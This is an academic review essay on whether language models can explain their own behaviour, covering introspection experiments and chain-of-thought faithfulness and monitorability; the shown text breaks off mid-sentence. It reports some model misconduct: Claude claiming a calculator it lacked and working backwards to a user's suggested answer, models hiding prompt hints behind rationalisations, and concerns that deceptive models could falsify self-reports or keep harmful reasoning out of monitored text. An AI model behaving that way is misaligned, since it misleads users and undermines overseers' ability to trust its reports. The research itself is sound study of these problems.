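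*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats a model's success at prediction as a fair approximation of how useful an explanation is to people, because earlier research found the two to be correlated. Hong and Roth's results give less reason for confidence in that approximation. Across their wider tests, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15, but improved people's accuracy by only two. On the questions that people had answered, the model judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Mayne and colleagues' scores are therefore good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but weaker evidence that people can use it.

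### What correct predictions leave open

An explanation can lead to perfect predictions and still be wrong about how the model works. If Claude's account of carrying teaches someone to add for the first time, she can predict its answer to every sum it gets right, because carrying and Claude's own method give the same totals. The explanation would score very high even though it describes steps that Claude apparently didn't take. It would have behavioural faithfulness but not mechanistic faithfulness, as would an explanation that a calculator looks up sums in a stored table when it actually adds digit by digit. Conversely, a complete and accurate list of the features active in Claude would score close to zero if no reader could make predictions from it.

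Mayne and colleagues checked whether the explanations contained anything another model could not have supplied. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then had the predictors try again. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The difference was smaller for the other four families, down to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3, but the models' own explanations always scored higher.

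In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior position for her age and education. The researchers then described an employee with a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when given each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

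The models narrowly met the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people, since an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit of a model's own. Much of what makes a self-explanation useful must therefore be general knowledge about why someone might give such an answer.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining tenth to privileged access, but a simpler cause is possible. GPT-5.2 may have learned from its training text that new employees often leave. That could influence both its prediction about an employee and its explanation of the prediction, without the explanation depending on what happened inside the network at the time. Similarly, a woman's twin sister might explain her choices better than a stranger could, without any access to her mind. Each outside model had also explained its own answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's, and wasn't trying to explain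 GPT-5.2. An observer who had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might have explained them as well as GPT-5.2 did.

We would expect better predictions on similar cases under either possibility, so they can't show which is right. A test like the one for the Lisbon booking could, because it changes the cause of the answer without changing the text available to the model.

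## Whether models can know the causes of their own behaviour

A model's self-explanations can help people predict its answers even if those explanations draw only on general knowledge. To test whether a model has any access to the causes of its own behaviour, researchers change something inside it, or something it has learned, and check whether its reports change to match. They call such access introspection but define it differently, so a result can count as introspection under one definition but not another.

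### What introspection requires

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan give a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. A model introspects when its report about its inner workings is true and those workings helped to cause the report. They applied this definition to Google's Gemini, asking it to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times. It had no way to do that, and they concluded that it was most likely imitating how people talk about their writing.

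"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" accepts a report by Gemini about its own temperature as a minimal example of introspection. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Gemini can't read the setting, but a high temperature makes its text more erratic. At a low temperature, Gemini described its recent replies as consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. The temperature had affected the report through its effect on the text.

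*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) also requires a report to be faithful, meaning accurate, and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds that the reported state must influence the report inside the network. This excludes cases where a model works out its state by reading its own earlier text, as in the temperature example.

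Lindsey also requires the model to register the state before reporting it. Researchers could stimulate the neurons that push a model to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be accurate and would depend on the state, but the model might not have recognised the thought before writing the word.

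In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to Comșa and Shanahan's definition with a different example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and his report depends on the state of his body, but it isn't introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. They therefore require privileged access, meaning that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

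*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) also defines introspection by comparison with an outsider. Under this definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

### Where the definitions disagree

A lucky guess about the cause of a model's behaviour does not count as knowledge under any definition, because nothing links the guess to that cause and another model could have guessed the same.

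Reports are harder to judge when a model has been given descriptions of itself. GPT-4o can truthfully write "I am GPT-4o" because its developers put that sentence in its training data or its prompt. The report isn't grounded, because it would have stayed the same if the developers had changed the model and left the sentence alone. This is so even though a causal chain runs from the model to the report through the developers. Comșa and Shanahan would exclude the report too, since they want it to rest on the model's internal activity at the time. It is becoming easier to mistake such reports for grounded ones, because training text now includes research on language models. A newer model that describes two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59 could be repeating what researchers published about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

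The definitions differ on cases where an outside model does just as well. Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) at temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Models judging their own sentences did no better than other models judging the same sentences, and neither did better than chance. The reports therefore showed neither accuracy nor privileged access, so temperature is a poor example even under the less demanding definition.

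If an outsider could explain a model's behaviour as accurately as the model does, that would not by itself show that the model's report was ungrounded. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, people know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. A friend who hears a woman's stomach rumble may judge her hunger as accurately as she does, but she didn't find out she was hungry by listening to it. Privileged access matters most to people who want to learn things from a model that they couldn't learn more easily by watching it. Whether the model knows why it acted depends on whether its report is accurate and grounded.

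### Comparing a model with its near twins

A model's knowledge of language is a convenient subject for testing self-reports, because researchers can measure it directly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with one grammatical and the other not. A model's preference for sentence $S_1$ over $S_2$ is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities it gives them:

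$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They then asked each model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If model A can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match model B's probabilities, even if the two models are nearly identical. Some of the 21 open models they tested differed only in the random values from which training began.

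The models answered the grammar questions well, but their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict, so there was no sign of privileged access to those probabilities. The researchers found the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was a string of random words with no right answer. They accept that larger commercial models might do better.

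Binder and colleagues did find an advantage, after training models for the task. They asked questions such as what the second character of the model's response would be if someone asked it to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, the results were:

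| Model whose behaviour is in question | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More training would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The researchers also fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on samples of Claude's behaviour, without any further questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. This is some evidence of grounding, since the predictions changed along with the behaviour they described.

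In their grammar study, Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues compared very different models, so a model might predict itself better because it resembles itself more than the others. The test with changed behaviour partly addresses this objection, but it doesn't compare the model with a near-identical copy.

These predictions also describe what a model would do without explaining why. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out the start of its answer and then reads off the second letter. If so, it should fail when the answer is too long to work out internally, and it did fail to predict the main character of a story it would write. It also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, which is of more practical interest. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5%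 of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama 76.5% of the time.

An outsider can sometimes predict a model's internal states from the question alone. The researchers who measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" figured in models' activations also showed the models examples of such measurements, then asked them to sort measurements of themselves into three bands. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel gave a simple classifier only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented before any layer processes them. The classifier chose the correct band for the strength of the true answer 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. The models may still have consulted their own states, but their scores are not evidence that they did.

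### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey avoids this problem by changing a model's activations without changing the text it reads. To get a pattern for "dust", he recorded Claude's activation after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told Claude that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern $v$ to its activations with a chosen strength $s$:

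$$a' = a + s\,v$$

A trial counted as a success only if Claude coherently reported an injected thought and identified the concept. It also had to report the injection before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial Claude models reported one. A report of an injected thought from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is only weak evidence that there was none. For example, when the injected concept was "ocean", Claude replied in one trial, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

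The false-alarm rate depended on training. Models given only the first stage of training produced false alarms fairly often, and none had more successes than false alarms. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also produced many false alarms.

Lindsey checked whether an injection simply makes Claude more likely to answer "yes", and found that injecting the same concepts did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions. He also checked whether Claude reported an injection only because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as dust. When he changed the prompt so that Claude could name a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of trials.

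The successes are accurate and clearly grounded, because only the activations changed. But Lindsey did not show directly that Claude represented the injected concept as a thought of its own. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could pass a detection test without monitoring anything, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. The four open models they tested often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald likewise argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

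These objections apply less directly to Opus 4.1, which had to name the concept and which outside researchers could not test without access to its activations. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is also more favourable to the idea that models can introspect. It traces reports back to changes in activations and finds that the model processes information about its state before it starts to answer.

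Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it did something. He put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't belong and asked about it in the next turn. Claude said the word was an accident. When he repeated the test but injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that came before the word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word suited the conversation. But the second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had written the word. A report can depend on a real internal state and still misidentify what caused the behaviour.

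### Preferences that nobody put into words

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report what they give weight to when they choose. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each option had five attributes, for example its size and the height of its ceilings. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always preferred the option with the higher score,

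$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$ on a common scale and $w_i$ is its weight. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, and the weights themselves never appeared in the examples.

The models then made new choices for the characters, and the researchers calculated from these choices which weights each model was using. These weights matched the intended ones closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with those in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the examples, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result.

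The researchers next trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not planted. For new characters whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best comparable result for people is about 0.80.

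The reports are moderately accurate, but the experiment doesn't show that they are grounded. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught the model to choose quiet flats for him and to describe him as someone who likes quiet. The description would then be accurate without depending on how the model chooses. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on whether the models introspected. Their results don't meet Song and colleagues' condition of privileged access either, because an outsider can recover the weights from a model's choices with a standard statistical method, as the researchers did.

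### Whether choosing and reporting share a mechanism

In October 2026 Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models to look for a connection between choosing and reporting. They kept the original parameters of Qwen3-32B fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, only on the characters' choices. In a copy saved after 1,000 steps, the correlation between the weights the model used and the intended ones was 0.82, but the correlation between the weights it reported and those it used was only 0.25. By 3,000 steps the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although no one had trained the model to report anything.

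The researchers compared the two copies by removing the adapter's weights a few layers at a time. The copy that reported accurately lost its preferences five or six layers earlier, which suggests that training had moved the preferences towards the start of the network. They suspect that the parts of a network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. Results from a smaller model with 40 layers support this. That model could not report accurately when they trained all its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

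They then looked for evidence of grounding without reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with both members of a pair learning the same new character from the same data. One was built on the early copy and reported badly, and the other was built on the later copy and reported well. For each part of an adapter, they estimated how much it mattered to the model's choices and how much to its reports. This gives two lists of numbers, $d$ for decisions and $r$ for reports, whose similarity is

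$$\frac{d \cdot r}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions to both tasks, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. An intervention gave a similar result. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most to one task, the other task partly recovered too. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts for the same recovery.

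This is better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, because it connects the report to the mechanism that makes the choice. But the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is not strong evidence that a particular model's reports are ungrounded. An accurate reporter with a low score could be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator". Every accurate reporter was also built on the copy with more training, so the higher similarity might come from the extra training and have little to do with accuracy. To check this, the researchers looked at 100 characters within the early copy alone. Its reports tended to be more accurate for characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197.

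The sudden improvement in reporting may also be specific to one model. In Google's Gemma 4, reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so explanations that were correct when researchers collected them may describe an earlier version. In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues reported that models trained in this way can still come to describe their current behaviour.

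In their main experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how a model called Qwen3-8B answered with the hint and without it. If it chose A with the hint and B without, the correct explanation was that removing the hint would change its answer to B. They trained the model on many such explanations, and at the same time penalised it for drifting away from its original answers:

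$$\text{loss} = \text{error in explanations} + \lambda \times \text{drift in behaviour}$$

The trained model's behaviour still drifted somewhat from the original's. For example, the original might have followed the hint on a new question where the trained model would answer B with or without it. When the two versions called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its own current behaviour 79% of the time. If it had only learned to imitate the explanations, it should have described the original's behaviour instead.

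The researchers ran two further tasks. In one, the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit and had to say whether its verdict depended on whether the story was told in the first or third person. Where its current and original behaviour differed, its explanations matched its current behaviour 82% of the time. In the other, it had to say whether it would still refuse or grant a request if the user had not claimed a role, such as being a teacher, and the figure was 63%. When the researchers removed the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero, the models described their original behaviour better than their current behaviour.

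Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model had become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the first trained model. The copy got 78.5% of the explanations right, while the first model got about 88% right for itself. This resembles Binder and colleagues' test for privileged access, with a near-identical model as the outsider. The effect persisted when all the training explanations came from Llama, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the examples. The model still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy about itself fell to 69%.

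For the hint task, the researchers also took two questions with the same hint, one where the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't, and copied activations from one to the other, one position and layer at a time. The effects on the model's answers and on its explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. This supports grounding, because the same internal changes altered the behaviour and the report together.

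The hint task is also closer than the others to the question of why a model acts. On Woodward's account, a hint helped cause an answer if removing it would have changed the answer, and the model had to report whether it would have. This is much less than knowing one's reasons, because the researchers told the model which feature of the question to consider, and it only had to say whether that feature made a difference.

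### How far these results reach

Plunkett and colleagues also gave their models a list of five attributes to rate. If a model's choices had depended on which flat came first, it would have had nowhere to report that. Shoppers explaining their choice of stockings have to identify the cause without such a list, as does a model explaining why it booked a flight.

Most of the positive results depend on training for a narrow task. Guo and colleagues found that before training, Qwen3-8B gave the right explanation only 14% to 18% of the time on their three tasks, even when given examples. They trained and tested each model on a single task, so nobody knows whether a model that has learned to report the effect of hints could also report the effect of a user's stated job. Binder and colleagues tested their trained models on other kinds of self-knowledge and found no consistent improvement.

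*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour after ordinary training, although success on one task does not readily carry over to others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from the mixed results that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

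The experiments were also possible only because the researchers knew the right answer. They had planted the concept or the weights themselves, or could run the model again without the hint. Atkinson and colleagues hope that their similarity measure will one day help where no such check exists, but they point out that no internal measure can be validated without cases where someone knows the truth. Their cases involved five numbers and a simple formula, and they don't know whether the measure would work when a model's reasons are more complicated.

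The models in these experiments also had no incentive to misreport their reasons. Guo and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to deceive might no longer explain itself accurately. The process that produces its behaviour might influence its report in order to make the report false. The report would then depend causally on the real reason, and someone who tested only for that dependence could mistake the lie for introspection.

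## Whether written reasoning explains the answer that follows it

A model that explains itself after answering may be inventing the explanation, but a chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the model's input when it answers. Many researchers therefore hope that reading it reveals part of what caused the answer.

### The argument from necessity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, information moves only from the first layer towards the last while the model computes a token. This limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence. But each token it writes enters again at the first layer. Writing a result down is therefore the only way to carry it from the late layers back to the early ones.

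The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some problems take more steps in a row than the network can carry out without writing anything.
2. To solve such a problem, the model must write intermediate results in its chain of thought.
3. It uses those results to compute the answer.
4. People can understand what it writes.

Anyone who reads the chain of thought for such a problem therefore sees part of what caused the answer.

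The fourth premise doesn't follow from the design of the network, because a model could use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly use words as people do, having learned from human text, but they warn that further training could make the reasoning less readable. They claim only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. The rest could take place in the activations, so the text could look harmless even if the hidden reasoning was harmful.

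On easier problems, a model may write out reasoning that it doesn't need. Scott Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalisation. Computation is like multiplying 4,718 by 362 on paper, where a person needs the written lines to reach the answer, and rationalisation is like listing a car's advantages after deciding to buy it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) discusses this distinction.

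### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Xin tested the first three premises with a simple puzzle in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (October 2026). Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to say where they end up after a list of swaps. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 4.2% of the time.

Twelve of the models from three families could track the letters reasonably well when they wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Without written steps, these models averaged 4.1% on puzzles with four or more swaps, which is no better than guessing. With written steps, Qwen3-14B solved nearly all the puzzles with 24 swaps. The first premise therefore holds for this puzzle and these models. With only two swaps, models sometimes solved the puzzle without written steps, and accuracy rose from 9% for the smallest fine-tuned Qwen3 model to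 58% for the largest.

Xin then changed one written step and let the model continue. Suppose the letters start as ABCD and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, giving BACD. Xin might change the written BACD to DACB. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the text will answer DABC, while one that has tracked the letters internally will answer BADC.

The smallest Qwen3 models followed the changed step to its consequence 16% to 18% of the time, and the largest did so 97% to 100% of the time. Much of this difference was because small models lost track of the letters. But even when Xin counted only puzzles on which a model's own steps had been right up to that point, the smallest followed the change 39% to 44% of the time. Models returned to the true arrangement at most 6% of the time.

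Larger models therefore relied more on their written steps, whereas Tamera Lanham and colleagues had found in 2023 that larger models often relied on them less. Xin attributes this difference to how hard a task is for the particular model. A larger model can solve more problems without writing out steps, so its steps matter less on those problems, but it makes better use of them on problems that require them. This is plausible, but Xin tested only one artificial puzzle, on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode. Much larger models may be able to do more swaps internally.

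Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern with more ordinary questions. They took a model's correct answers, changed one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Two people who checked a random sample put the last figure at 24%, but the order of the three stayed the same. When the researchers changed numbers in long calculations, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time.

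Jia and Mu call the written steps "decorative" on easy tasks. That goes slightly too far, because the original question was still in the prompt. A model that ignores a false step may have recomputed the result from the question, and might still have used a true step.

### Which steps matter

Even if the answer depends on the text, a reader may not be able to tell which steps made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by making a model restart its reasoning 50 times from each point in the text. They counted how often it reached its original answer, and defined the importance of a step as

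$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text up to and including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step}).$$

In one geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two sentences look equally important, only the second changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to about 94% by leading the model to a wrong sign.

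In mathematical answers from a small Qwen3 model, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues trained other models to find these steps from the text alone. When the original answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of the steps that the better of these models ranked in the top 0.5% were important. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were, although measurement noise would have allowed about 72%.

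A step can score zero and still be necessary. If a model is certain to work out a particular result next, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer, even if the model couldn't reach that answer without it. Du and colleagues therefore measured which steps settled the outcome, but a reader may also want to know which steps were necessary.

### A square root and two cosines

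Changing the text shows whether the answer depends on a written step, but not how the network's computation produced that step. Jia and Mu point out that these are separate questions. The Anthropic team that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 also used attribution graphs to examine the link between computation and text in three other calculations.

One calculation required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote that it was 0.8, and the graph showed features that computed the square root of 64. The text accurately described what the network had done.

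Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't compute directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no real calculation, though it may have missed one, so Claude was apparently guessing.

The third calculation used the same cosine, which Claude had to multiply by 5. This time the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph showed that Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude's reasoning led to the new answer. In the square-root problem, Claude reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

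The backwards calculation exposes a gap in the argument from necessity. If Claude really did get 4 by multiplying its written value of 0.8 by 5, Xin's test would show that the answer depended on the written step. But the text would still mislead readers into thinking that 0.8 came from the cosine.

The argument also assumes that the model solves the problem by working through it. If the problem is too hard even with written steps, the model can make up the steps, and if the prompt supplies an answer, the model doesn't need them. The square root example shows that written steps can be accurate even when they aren't needed, since the calculation was easy enough for Claude to do internally.

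### Influences that the text leaves out

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless someone has tested the reasoning in other ways. They first published the paper in July 2025 and have since revised it.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant an influence in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for a new question even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

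Those models predate the ones that developers train to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of the newer kind by adding a hint such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Training for reasoning may help somewhat, since in another study DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training.

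Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- **Completeness.** The text includes every important cause, though not every detail of the computation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

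When a model copies a hint and then argues for it, its written reasoning is incomplete, and usually the answer doesn't depend on that reasoning either. A model can also fail by correcting an error without saying so. For example, it might write that the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle is 16 and then use the correct value, 13. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside the written reasoning.

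Soundness shouldn't be a requirement for written reasoning to explain an answer. Barez and colleagues themselves admit that a model may reason badly, and a text that accurately records bad reasoning still explains the answer, just as Othello's mistaken belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he killed her.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint experiments count accounts as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. Any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains labelled unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints far more often when given more computation to answer, up to 90% of the time in some settings. And an unmentioned hint could change the answer through the written steps, which means that those steps influenced the answer.

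If a model chose C but would have chosen B without a hint, written reasoning that omits the hint doesn't explain why the model chose C rather than B. The rest of the reasoning may still be relevant.

There is also evidence that a hint can determine a model's answer in place of its reasoning. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 stories in which the author had, by wide agreement, behaved badly, and asked for a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the verdict. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had mostly settled the verdict beforehand. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that classifiers applied to a model's activations could detect this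 kind of rationalising even when it was hard to see in the text.

These results are compatible with the argument from necessity, because a hint lets the model answer without working through the problem. In their revised paper, Barez and colleagues accept that the chain of thought may be a real part of the computation on difficult tasks, and they recommend judging its faithfulness task by task. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, so the two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

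They differ more in what they want from the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* recommends treating a chain of thought more as a scratchpad the model uses for memory and planning than as a story about how it reasoned. A safety researcher looking for signs of a dangerous plan can learn a lot from a scratchpad with gaps, but this is less reassuring for a doctor who takes the text as the reason for a diagnosis. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers involving chain of thought, and estimate that 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text was faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

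### Visible, faithful, localisable, monitorable

Li and colleagues argue that researchers often test one property of a chain of thought and then claim another. They distinguish four:

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer read the reasoning? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Measurements of activations, and interventions on them |
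| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers find a small part of the network that controls the behaviour? | An intervention on that part that changes the behaviour predictably |
| Monitorability | Can an observer detect a given property of the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a simple rule |

Li and colleagues support the distinction with two case studies. In the first, DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, examined computer code for security flaws. They found an activation pattern that tended to appear when the model wrote that it had found a flaw. Removing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the computation behind the verdict.

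They then used three OpenAI models to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect by majority vote. The models received the code, the reasoning, the verdict and a reference answer. Their labels matched a human expert's 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The OpenAI models accepted this fluent explanation, but it was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

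The judges failed because they couldn't assess the argument, even with the reference answer in front of them. Their poor results alone could be mistaken for evidence that the reasoning text was hiding something. Judging whether a technical analysis is correct is harder than noticing that a model has written down a plan to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about monitors that look for such plans.

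In the second case study, the prompt stated that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. On a question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, DeepSeek-14B correctly chose pilgrimage until the prompt attributed an answer about trade routes to a Stanford professor. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to identify which answers had changed in this way, and GPT-5.4 classified all 22 test cases correctly.

This success revealed little about the reasoning, because a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. In seven tests, the researchers also copied activations from a run without the false endorsement into a run with it, but they found no small part of the network that controlled the effect. The effect may be spread across the network, or the tests may have missed its source. About 73% of the reasoning texts mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't show whether or how the endorsement influenced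 the answer.

Li and colleagues imagine a university that uses the same model as a tutor. On this evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by a false appeal to authority, at least in similar cases, but it could not present the reasoning text to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

### What a reader may infer

Suppose the model that books a flight to Lisbon writes out its reasoning first. If it only has to find the lowest of five prices, it can probably do so without writing anything, and its remarks about price may be a rationalisation. But if the user wants the cheapest journey with two changes and a suitcase, the model might write down a total for each of 12 combinations. If it finds the cheapest one with the totals and usually fails without them, the totals very probably influenced its choice. An engineer can check by changing one total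 and letting the model continue to see whether its choice changes.

The user still can't infer that the totals were the only influence. The model may have left out some airlines before it began adding, for reasons it never wrote down. Its silence about an influence is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose that a hint decides half of a model's answers, and that the model mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and never in the others. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it decided the answer is

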